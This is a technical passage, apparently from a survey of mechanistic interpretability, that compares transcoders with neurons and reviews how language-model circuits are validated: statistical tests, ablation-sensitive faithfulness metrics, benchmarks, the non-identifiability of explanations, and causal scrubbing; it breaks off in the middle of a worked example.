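Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of the models they studied, these copies accounted for about half of all feature activity. They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. Many of the remaining features may therefore reflect the training run more than the model.

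They also built a replacement for Gemma 3 4B's MLPs that kept only the most active neurons and applied a trained linear correction. It reconstructed MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its predictions had lower KL divergence from the original model's. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve reconstruction without affecting behaviour.

Transcoders still have an advantage for very specific concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. A researcher can reasonably start with neurons, especially in later layers, and use transcoders where the neurons are too ambiguous to label.

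### Bringing attention into the graph

Using neurons does not solve the problem of attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's attention heads with thousands of smaller ones. Only a few are active at once, and each writes in a single direction. The same group has since combined these heads with transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with attention units as separate nodes. Like transcoders, these units are learned approximations, so graphs built from them need the same checks against the original model.

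*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that its own attention becomes sparse. Accounting for 90% of the effect between two features took 3.4 times fewer attention heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions in the sparse version of GPT-2 than in the ordinary one. But the simpler graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

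## Testing whether a discovered circuit is right

A search always returns some circuit, even if no small part of the model is responsible for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues checked their circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, but they had no standard for how good each score should be. Later researchers have compared circuits with random ones, repeated tests under different settings, and tried search methods on models whose circuits they know.

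### Statistical tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) describes an ideal circuit as one that performs as well as the full model, contains everything the model uses for the task, and has no unnecessary edges. The paper turns each property into a statistical test. In each test, the researcher rejects a null hypothesis only if the results would be unlikely were it true.

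The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model one prompt at a time. If s(C) and s(M) are their scores on a random prompt, the null hypothesis is

|P(s(C) > s(M)) − ½| < 0.1.

If the circuit and the full model are equivalent, each should outperform the other about half the time. The researcher counts how often the circuit does better and rejects equivalence if the share is too far from half.

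In the independence test, the researcher ablates the circuit and scores the rest of the model. The null hypothesis is that these scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores. If the rest of the model still does better on prompts where the full model does well, the circuit is missing something relevant. To see how strong a relationship chance could produce, the researcher shuffles one list of scores many times and measures the relationship after each shuffle.

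The minimality test looks for edges that do nothing useful. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. Repeating this at least 1,000 times shows how much the score changes when an irrelevant edge goes. The null hypothesis for a real edge e is

P(δ(e) > δ(irrelevant edge)) > 0.9,

where δ is the average change in score. Rejecting it for even one edge means that the circuit is not minimal.

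Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. Two of them are known exactly, because researchers wrote them as programs and compiled the programs into a transformer's weights. The last column shows how often the circuit outscored the full model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Circuit wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass | Identical by design |
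| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| Python task | Fail | Fail | Pass | 10% |
| Name task | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Greater-than task | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |

Shi and colleagues list the Python circuit as minimal in their main results, but this is doubtful because they report in an appendix that fewer than half of its edges mattered significantly more than irrelevant ones.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than failing it. A pass means only that the test did not detect a problem, which is more likely when the sample is small or noisy. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

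The failures on minimality can guide pruning. Starting with the least important edges, the researchers could remove about 20% of the edges from each GPT-2 small circuit with little effect on faithfulness. They could remove about half from the greater-than circuit.

All four discovered circuits were still much better than chance. Shi and colleagues built random circuits from random paths between input and output, and tested whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of them. The name and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges, while the induction and Python circuits passed when the random circuits contained 30% of the edges.

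Ablating the circuit itself gave less useful results. For the name and greater-than tasks, ablating the circuit with activations from corrupted prompts reduced performance more than ablating the whole model. A large drop in performance after ablating a circuit is therefore weak evidence that it contains the whole mechanism.

### How the scoring procedure changes the result

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any faithfulness score:

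- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what to replace the activations with
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to start from the clean or the corrupted prompt
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

They then rescored the name circuit. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with means, treating each token position separately, and the circuit had kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Resampling instead of using means lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. Calculating the means from more sentences raised it.

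Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially, which is surprising because it removes more of the model. When only the heads outside the circuit are ablated, the heads inside can still communicate along connections that the circuit doesn't include. Ablating edges and keeping positions separate gave a median score well above 100%. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because that version of the test most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. Some other combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

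Even the order of averaging affects a circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

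*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports exact scores for four circuits on the name task. A score of 0 matches the model with everything ablated, and 1 matches the full model.

| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resampling | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
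| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Of the four circuits, Edge Pruning's is the closest to the full model under resampling but the furthest from it under mean ablation. The circuit found by hand is the furthest under resampling but the second closest under mean ablation. The ranking of the circuits therefore depends on the ablation method.

Part of the reason is that the circuit's task depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues give the example of a model that has to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all the activations with their means, the model was right about 33% of the time, no better than guessing. When they resampled instead, using activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, accuracy was 0% because the model named that athlete's sport. With resampling, the circuit therefore has to overcome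 a specific wrong answer, rather than supply the right answer where there was none, as it does with means.

Often no single choice of ablation is correct. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the name circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for those who want to take that for granted.

### Models with planted circuits

A search method is easier to judge when researchers know which circuit it should find. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that there is no established way to get a provably correct circuit for an ordinary trained transformer. Researchers therefore build models around circuits they design themselves.

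Tracr compiled the two programs that Shi and colleagues tested. It takes a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and produces weights that carry it out. These weights look unlike those of a trained model. InterpBench, a collection of test models, gets more realistic weights by training a new transformer to perform the same computation with the same circuit. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied the same training to 30 more programs, only 8 of the resulting models passed its check.

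Even a planted circuit is correct only for a particular kind of ablation. For example, one Tracr program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". One edge in the compiled model carries several kinds of information, of which the program uses only the tokens' positions. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the positions, but not under resampling from another input, which leaves them unchanged.

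Conmy and colleagues scored search methods that relied on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, so the methods appeared to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues repeated the comparison with the circuit that resampling requires, ACDC and two older methods recovered it perfectly, both for this program and for one that reverses a sequence.

Whether a discovered circuit counts as right also depends on how researchers draw the graph. InterpBench specifies its planted circuits as lists of nodes to keep. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted these into lists of edges. In one model, the published graph had 30 edges between the listed nodes, but reproducing the planted circuit's outputs took 587 edges because the nodes also send signals along connections that the graph leaves out.

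### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets up a standard comparison of search methods. It covers the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The four language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. All methods are compared using the same corrupted prompts, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

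The benchmark uses the normalised faithfulness score from the work on feature circuits, here written f, with the logit difference as the metric. Since the result depends on the circuit's size, Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. If Cₖ is the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges, the two overall scores are

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

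The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits do better on the task, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when they behave more like the full model. If f were 1.5 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5. A perfect copy of the model would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, so the circuits would score better than the copy on CPR but worse on CMD. CMD is therefore more relevant for someone who wants to explain the model.

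In the original comparison, EAP-IG did best on average. Methods that select whole nodes did badly because each selected node counts as all of its outgoing edges. Exact patching of every edge had the best CMD for GPT-2 small on the name task, but on an InterpBench model it ranked the planted edges worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

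In 2025, other researchers competed on the benchmark in a shared task. Three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team averaged the scores from several versions of EAP and from Edge Pruning. Another discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when the team resampled the training prompts, then controlled the proportion of positive edges in the circuit. The third entered IPE, which searches over whole paths. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on the private test set, and the table shows those for the name task.

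| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Averaged scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Unstable edges removed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| IPE | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7, so most of these methods have little room left to improve their CMD. The highest CPR, 2.43, means the circuits preferred the right name far more strongly than GPT-2 small does. The methods differ more on harder tasks. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, for example, the method that removes unstable edges had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

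More recent methods have improved the scores again. Arora and colleagues report that their gradient method, RelP, had the best CMD on three of the five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method that learns its attribution scores through training. This method beat the runner-up by 45.9% to 343.0% on every combination of model and benchmark.

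In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that this method's circuits can greatly overshoot the full model's performance. On their own tasks, the method had the highest CPR of those they compared, but also the worst CMD. Their alternative, JuntaLearner, patches large sets of heads at once and gradually shrinks the sets to learn which heads matter. On the benchmark's public test set, JuntaLearner had a better CMD than the Matryoshka circuits.

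They also criticise both scores for giving too little weight to small circuits. Circuits with up to 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of the total, yet the circuits people study by hand are usually much smaller than that. Their own summary score gives small circuits more weight.

They add two checks based on removing the circuit. The first, which they call kill, is

kill(C) = (m(M) − m(M∖C)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

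where m is the average logit difference, M is the full model, M∖C is the model with only the circuit's heads ablated, and ∅ is the model with every head ablated. A value of 1 means that ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating every head. The second, net, subtracts the average damage to the model's other tasks. A circuit made of general-purpose heads can have a high kill score and a low net score. To calculate net, Vaidyanathan and colleagues cap the first term at 1, so a circuit gets no extra credit if its removal does more damage than ablating everything. JuntaLearner beat the Matryoshka circuits on both checks too.

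### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit can score well on average even if it gives the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. In one set of 26,000 sentences for the name task, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name only 225 times. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model more than 99% of the time but would explain none of the model's errors.

Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately for sentences the model gets right and sentences it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit found by hand gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the first group but only 15.2% of the second. EAP-IG's much larger circuit matched 41.7% of the errors, while guessing between the two names would have matched half. In general, part of the problem is that models often make mistakes when two answers have similar scores, so a small inaccuracy in the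 circuit can change the outcome. But the gap on the name task remained when the researchers compared errors with correct answers whose scores were equally close.

They then looked for the missing parts. Adding 63 combinations of heads and token positions to the hand-found circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of a similar size did less well, and so did shifting the output towards the wrong name. So despite its high average score, the original circuit had left out heads that help determine the model's answer.

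### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits as well as to judge a finished one. Geng and colleagues tested how often this leads them to choose the wrong one:

1. They took two circuits of the same size for the same task.
2. On 100 prompts, they calculated a faithfulness score F for each circuit, which is higher when the KL divergence from the full model is lower.
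3. On 100 other prompts, they measured Q, the share of answers on which the circuit matched the full model. For the greater-than task, they used the share of correct answers instead. They always measured Q with resampling.
4. They counted a misranking if the circuit with the lower Q had the higher F.

They first tried this on edited versions of known circuits, in which they replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the components. They used four circuits that researchers had found in trained language models and ten planted in InterpBench models. When F also used resampling, comparisons between edited circuits were wrong in 4.4% to 7.8% of cases for the trained models, depending on the task, and in 0.7% to 16.3% for InterpBench.

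They then compared circuits that search methods had found in the trained models. Edge-SP adapts an older method of learning masks to edges. The table shows how often the worse of two circuits from the same method scored better on faithfulness.

| Search method | F with resampling | F with means | F with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
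| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Changing the metric didn't solve the problem. With resampling, the overall rate was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for the probability difference.

When resampling misranked a pair, choosing the worse circuit lowered Q by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, depending on the method. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is a single prompt, so some of these reversals may be noise. The misranking rates are higher for means and zeros partly because Q itself uses resampling.

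Neither point explains the largest failures. Under resampling, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs of edited circuits in the trained models had a gap of at least 5 points. On the greater-than task, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance, with an average gap of 25.5 points. In one InterpBench model, it misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an edited one, with an average gap of 61.3 points.

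Geng and colleagues suspected that ablation caused the misrankings, because replacing signals may disrupt one circuit more than another. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search methods' circuits and restored some of the excluded connections to their normal values. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections for each pair, and counted a selection as successful only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the possible groups of connections was enough.

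Because each pair had so many attempts, the experiment shows that some restoration can correct the ranking, but not that most would. The restored signals may also contain information that the circuit could not compute itself, so Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new way to score circuits. Q is limited too, because two circuits can give the same answers using different mechanisms.

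### What a circuit report should state

A reader needs at least the following information to judge a new circuit:

- **The task:** the model, the clean and corrupted prompts, the metric, and which prompts the researchers kept back for testing.
- **The graph:** what the nodes are, whether the circuit specifies edges and token positions, and what share of the full graph it contains.
- **The ablation:** what replaced the missing activations, whether the researchers ablated nodes or edges, and how they averaged over prompts.
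- **Faithfulness under more than one ablation**, with scores above 100% treated as a mismatch with the model.
- **Comparisons:** the scores of the fully ablated model, random circuits of the same size, and the circuit without its least important edges.
- **The effect of removing the circuit**, on this task and on others.
- **Agreement with the model's answers**, with separate figures for the prompts it gets right and wrong.

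## Testing whether a circuit holds on other inputs and is the only one

A circuit can score well on the kind of prompt researchers used to find it and still fail when the wording changes. A circuit with different edges might also score just as well on the same prompts. An ordinary faithfulness test would reveal neither problem, because it runs one circuit on one kind of prompt.

### Changing the wording of a task

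In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested circuits on different versions of the same task. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks: the name task, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the input is a list such as "The key is in box A, the cup is in box B", and the model must output the contents of one box.

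For each version, they ran EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness on related versions, using the normalised score (a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model). The table shows some results for the name task in Llama 3.1 8B. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a version they tested it on. The "extra sentence" version adds a sentence that repeats the correct name.

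| Circuit found on | Two people | Extra sentence | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Extra sentence | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Three people | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The circuit for three people also works for two, but the circuit for two people does much worse on three.

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task versions across three models, testing each version's circuit on the other version. A circuit failed if it scored below the other version's own circuit by more than the scores varied between random samples of test prompts. Both circuits worked in 43 pairs, only one worked in 86, and neither worked in 7. Four of those seven pairs came from the name task, where replacing names with labels such as "Person X" caused failures in both directions in all three models. The other three came from entity binding, where the versions asked about boxes at different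 places in the list.

The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. One mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. But some of the failures are tiny. Two of the five arithmetic pairs are in this group, although no arithmetic circuit fell short by more than about 0.03. The test also counts a circuit as successful even if it scores well above the full model. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. The eighth box's circuit passed on questions about the first box, but with a score of 1.22.

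### Grouping prompts before the search

Searching on every version at once does not solve the problem. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, while circuits found separately for each task scored 0.92 and 0.60. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. This suggests that the mixed circuit combined two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its high scores alone.

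Their alternative, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, groups the prompts before searching for circuits:

1. Run EAP-IG on each prompt separately to score every edge.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar patterns of marked edges.
4. Search for a circuit in each group, then test it on prompts from all the groups.

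The method sorted a mixture of name sentences and repeated sequences for GPT-2 small into seven groups, each containing only one of the two tasks. It also largely separated the two versions in each of the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. In four of those pairs, the new circuits clearly worked on different versions, and a fifth pair showed a weaker split. Random groups produced such a split in two pairs.

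For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently beat random grouping. When separating versions of one task, Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups themselves, because the algorithm's automatic choice produced too many. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, not as proof of separate mechanisms.

### Different edges with the same function

Grouping prompts by their edges makes sense only if different edges tend to indicate different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this by changing only how common the words in a prompt were. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. The researchers used words from four frequency bands and from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which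 gave 75 circuits.

The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366. But circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385, so most of the variation came from repeating the search on new prompts.

The researchers then tested whether edges found for only one band improved accuracy more on that band than on the others. They started with the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges unique to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

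The circuits did share a common core. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the smaller set found in all five and the full circuits. The researchers could see this core only when they ablated every edge outside the selected set. When they also kept the other edges leaving the same components, even the smaller set looked nearly complete, and its accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points.

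Two further experiments support the conclusion that the bands use one mechanism. In one, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position with the stream from another prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. These figures come from late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, so they are weaker evidence about the earlier steps.

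The other experiment checked that the method could detect separate mechanisms. The researchers trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on the first token. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. In those models, edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

In the largest Pythia model, however, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, the edges again worked well across frequency bands, and the imbalance did not recur.

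### Whether the two studies conflict

The results are compatible because the studies changed different things. Changing how common the words are does not seem to change the copying mechanism, but replacing names with labels or changing a box's place in a list sometimes may. The studies agree where they overlap. All nine pairs of repeated-sequence versions that Rai and colleagues tested worked in both directions.

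The studies differ on how strongly different edges suggest different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues cite low edge overlap as supporting evidence for separate mechanisms. But their circuits for adding two numbers and adding three numbers overlapped by only 0.36, and each circuit scored as well on the other version of the task as the circuit found for that version. This supports the warning in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different edges alone are weak evidence of different mechanisms.

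A circuit can also fail on new inputs because the search did a poor job. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on sentences with both name orders scored 0.73 on those sentences, while a circuit found on only one order scored 0.85. That 0.12 difference is about as large as the 0.13 shortfall that counted as a failure when the circuit for labels such as "Person X" was tested on names. Rai and colleagues' noise estimate covers variation from the choice of test prompts but not from the search. Repeating each search would show which failures are reliable. For now, the best evidence for separate mechanisms in the name task is that changing names to labels caused failures in all three models.

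### Searching for a different circuit on the same prompts

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits. They trained masks to find a circuit for the name task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They set everything outside each circuit to zero. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, with only 96 in common, an overlap of 4.1%. Both circuits gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on every test sentence. In 20 runs of the search, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

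They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways to perform the task. They distinguish these alternatives from backup heads because they believe the alternatives are already active when the model runs normally.

However, the edges that the circuits share account for much of their accuracy. With only a core of 11 edges, the model gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and with just three of those edges it did so 86.7% of the time. The three edges carry the input through the first MLP to the value of head 10.7, and from there to the output. In the full model, this negative head makes the correct name less likely. In the three-edge circuit, its query and key inputs are set to zero, so it should attend equally to every position. It would then suppress the repeated name most, because that name appears twice. This would give the right answer without showing how the full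 model finds it.

A stricter standard also produces more similar circuits. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning to match the model's full output distribution, the lowest overlap between any two runs was 0.34, compared with 0.064 when they scored only the answer to the task.

### Several explanations of one small network

Researchers who agree on a circuit may still disagree about what its parts compute. For example, in an invented network that computes the XOR of two inputs, both hidden neurons count how many inputs are 1.

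| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

One researcher might say that neuron 1 computes OR (its value is at least 1), neuron 2 computes AND (its value is 2), and the output is "OR but not AND". Another might swap the two neurons' roles. Both explanations give the right output for every input, so we cannot tell from the table which is correct.

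This problem is called non-identifiability: more than one explanation fits the evidence and meets the standards for judging it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common it is by enumerating explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 logic-gate interpretations each.

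As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

Logic gates have very few possible inputs, which may make the problem worse than it would be in a language model. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

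### Choosing between explanations

One response is to add interventions. Suppose the last step of the invented network outputs 1 when neuron 1 is at least 1 and neuron 2 is less than 2. A researcher runs the network on 0 and 0, but changes neuron 1 from 0 to 1. The output should become 1 if neuron 1 computes OR, and stay at 0 if it computes AND. The network outputs 1, which rules out the AND explanation.

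Interventions may still leave many possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues tested two possible algorithms for their XOR network by swapping activations between inputs. Both algorithms could predict the result of every swap, with a total of 159 successful ways to match their steps to groups of neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify anything it leaves out. Causal scrubbing also tests what an explanation leaves out, although some wrong explanations pass it.

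Adding inputs can also rule out circuits that rely on shortcuts. When Chen and colleagues banned the three edges described above, their search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full name task, but it did find good circuits when they treated the two name orders as separate tasks. If the correct name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by choosing the first name regardless of which name is repeated, but it would fail when the order is reversed. The new inputs should still be scored separately, because a search on the combined data may join two mechanisms into one circuit.

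Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation. This is useful for choosing what to study first, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. Simplicity also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the three-edge circuit is extremely simple but probably misrepresents how the model uses head 10.7.

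Researchers can also accept several explanations if each one serves their purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to suppress a behaviour may need only one circuit that lets them do so reliably. Predicting how a model will act in new situations requires more than one such circuit, and the most useful inputs to test next are those for which the explanations make different predictions.

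## Running causal scrubbing step by step

Two researchers who agree on a circuit's nodes and edges will get the same faithfulness score, even if they disagree about what the nodes compute. Causal scrubbing can score their explanations differently because each researcher's claims about the nodes determine which activations the test swaps.

### Stating the hypothesis

Redwood Research defines a hypothesis as three things, written (G, I, c):

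- G is the model's computational graph. It includes the calculation of the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, so the input to G contains the correct label as well as whatever the model reads.
- I is the interpretation graph, in which each node computes a quantity that a person can understand.
- c is a map from the nodes of I to nodes of G. It shows which part of the model is supposed to compute each quantity.

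The map must give each node of I its own node in G. If one quantity feeds into another in I, the matching components must have an edge between them in G. Both graphs have a single input and a single output, and the map pairs input with input and output with output. If a node of G has no partner in I, the researcher is claiming that it doesn't matter for the behaviour.

To run the test, we only need to know which inputs give the same value at each node of I. The map therefore does not specify how an activation encodes a quantity, such as whether a head represents "yes" with a large number or a small one.

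### Redrawing the model's graph

A model's components rarely match the quantities in an explanation one for one, so the researcher can first redraw G, as long as the new graph gives exactly the same output on every input. For example, they can make two copies of a node that later components use in different ways, or merge several nodes that together compute one quantity.

They can also split a component into a predicted part and a remainder:

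MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x)).

This equation is true for any function f, so the rewrite is always allowed. The researcher then claims that f(x) matters and the remainder does not. Suppose the MLP outputs 5.3 on some input and f predicts 5. The test keeps the 5 but replaces the remainder of 0.3 with the remainder from a random input, perhaps −0.2, which gives 4.8. If f is a poor description of the MLP, the remainder will contain useful information, and replacing it will make the model perform worse.

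Similar algebra helps with neurons that do several jobs. If a neuron squares the sum of two unrelated signals, its output is

(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂.

A researcher can claim that the model uses the two squares and that the last term is just interference. Redwood Research recommends this approach for models that store several features in the same neurons, though the redrawn graph may be much larger than the original.

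An exact rewrite doesn't have to reflect how the model works. For example, a researcher could replace the whole network with a table listing its output for every input. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of Redwood Research's work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes this freedom to rewrite as one of the method's biggest theoretical problems.

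### The algorithm

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, choosing which input each part of the model will run on. In the steps below, a node's parents are the nodes that feed directly into it, and a parent is important if it has a partner in I that feeds into the current node's partner.

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and start at the output node.
2. For each important parent of the current node, find all the inputs that give the same value as the reference at the parent's partner in I. Draw one of them at random.
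3. Make that input the new reference for that parent, move to the parent, and repeat from step 2. Stop on reaching the model's input.
4. For the unimportant parents of the current node, draw one random input from the whole dataset and use their ordinary activations on it.
5. Once all of a node's parents have activations, compute the node and pass the result forward.
6. Record the loss at the output. Repeat with many reference inputs and take the average.

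If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should be the same as the original model's.

Barez and colleagues describe interchange interventions as the other popular way to test such claims. In those experiments, researchers swap an activation to change a quantity and check how the output responds, whereas causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged.

### A worked example

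Redwood Research illustrates the method with a model that reads three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. Components A, B and C each read all three numbers, and D combines their outputs into a prediction. The researcher claims that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is above 3, C is irrelevant, and D predicts true if either check succeeds.

The dataset below contains Redwood Research's two example inputs, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), and four invented ones. The last three columns show the values in the interpretation graph.

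| Input | Label | A: first above 3 | B: second above 3 | D: A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6, 7) | True | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (8, 0, 4) | True | Yes | No | Yes |
| (7, 4, 2) | True | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (2, 9, 1) | True | No | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 3, 8) | False | No | No | No |
| (0, 2, 5) | False | No | No | No |

When the reference is (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis allows these swaps:

| Part of the model | The other input must have | Inputs allowed |
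|---|---|---|
| Output of D | A first or second number above 3 | (5, 6, 7), (8, 0, 4), (7, 4, 2), (2, 9, 1) |
| Output of A | A first number above 3 | (5, 6, 7), (8, 0, 4), (7, 4, 2) |
| Output of B | A second number above 3 | (5, 6, 7), (7, 4, 2), (2, 9, 1) |
| Output of C | Anything | All six |
| Second and third numbers read by A | Anything | All six |
| First and third numbers read by B | Anything | All six |
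| First number read by A | A first number of 5 | (5, 6, 7) |
| Second number read by B | A second number of 6 | (5, 6, 7) |

The label can come from any input labelled True, which changes nothing.

The swaps build on one another. Once the algorithm has drawn a new input for D, that input replaces (5, 6, 7) as the reference for A and B. A complete run might go like this:

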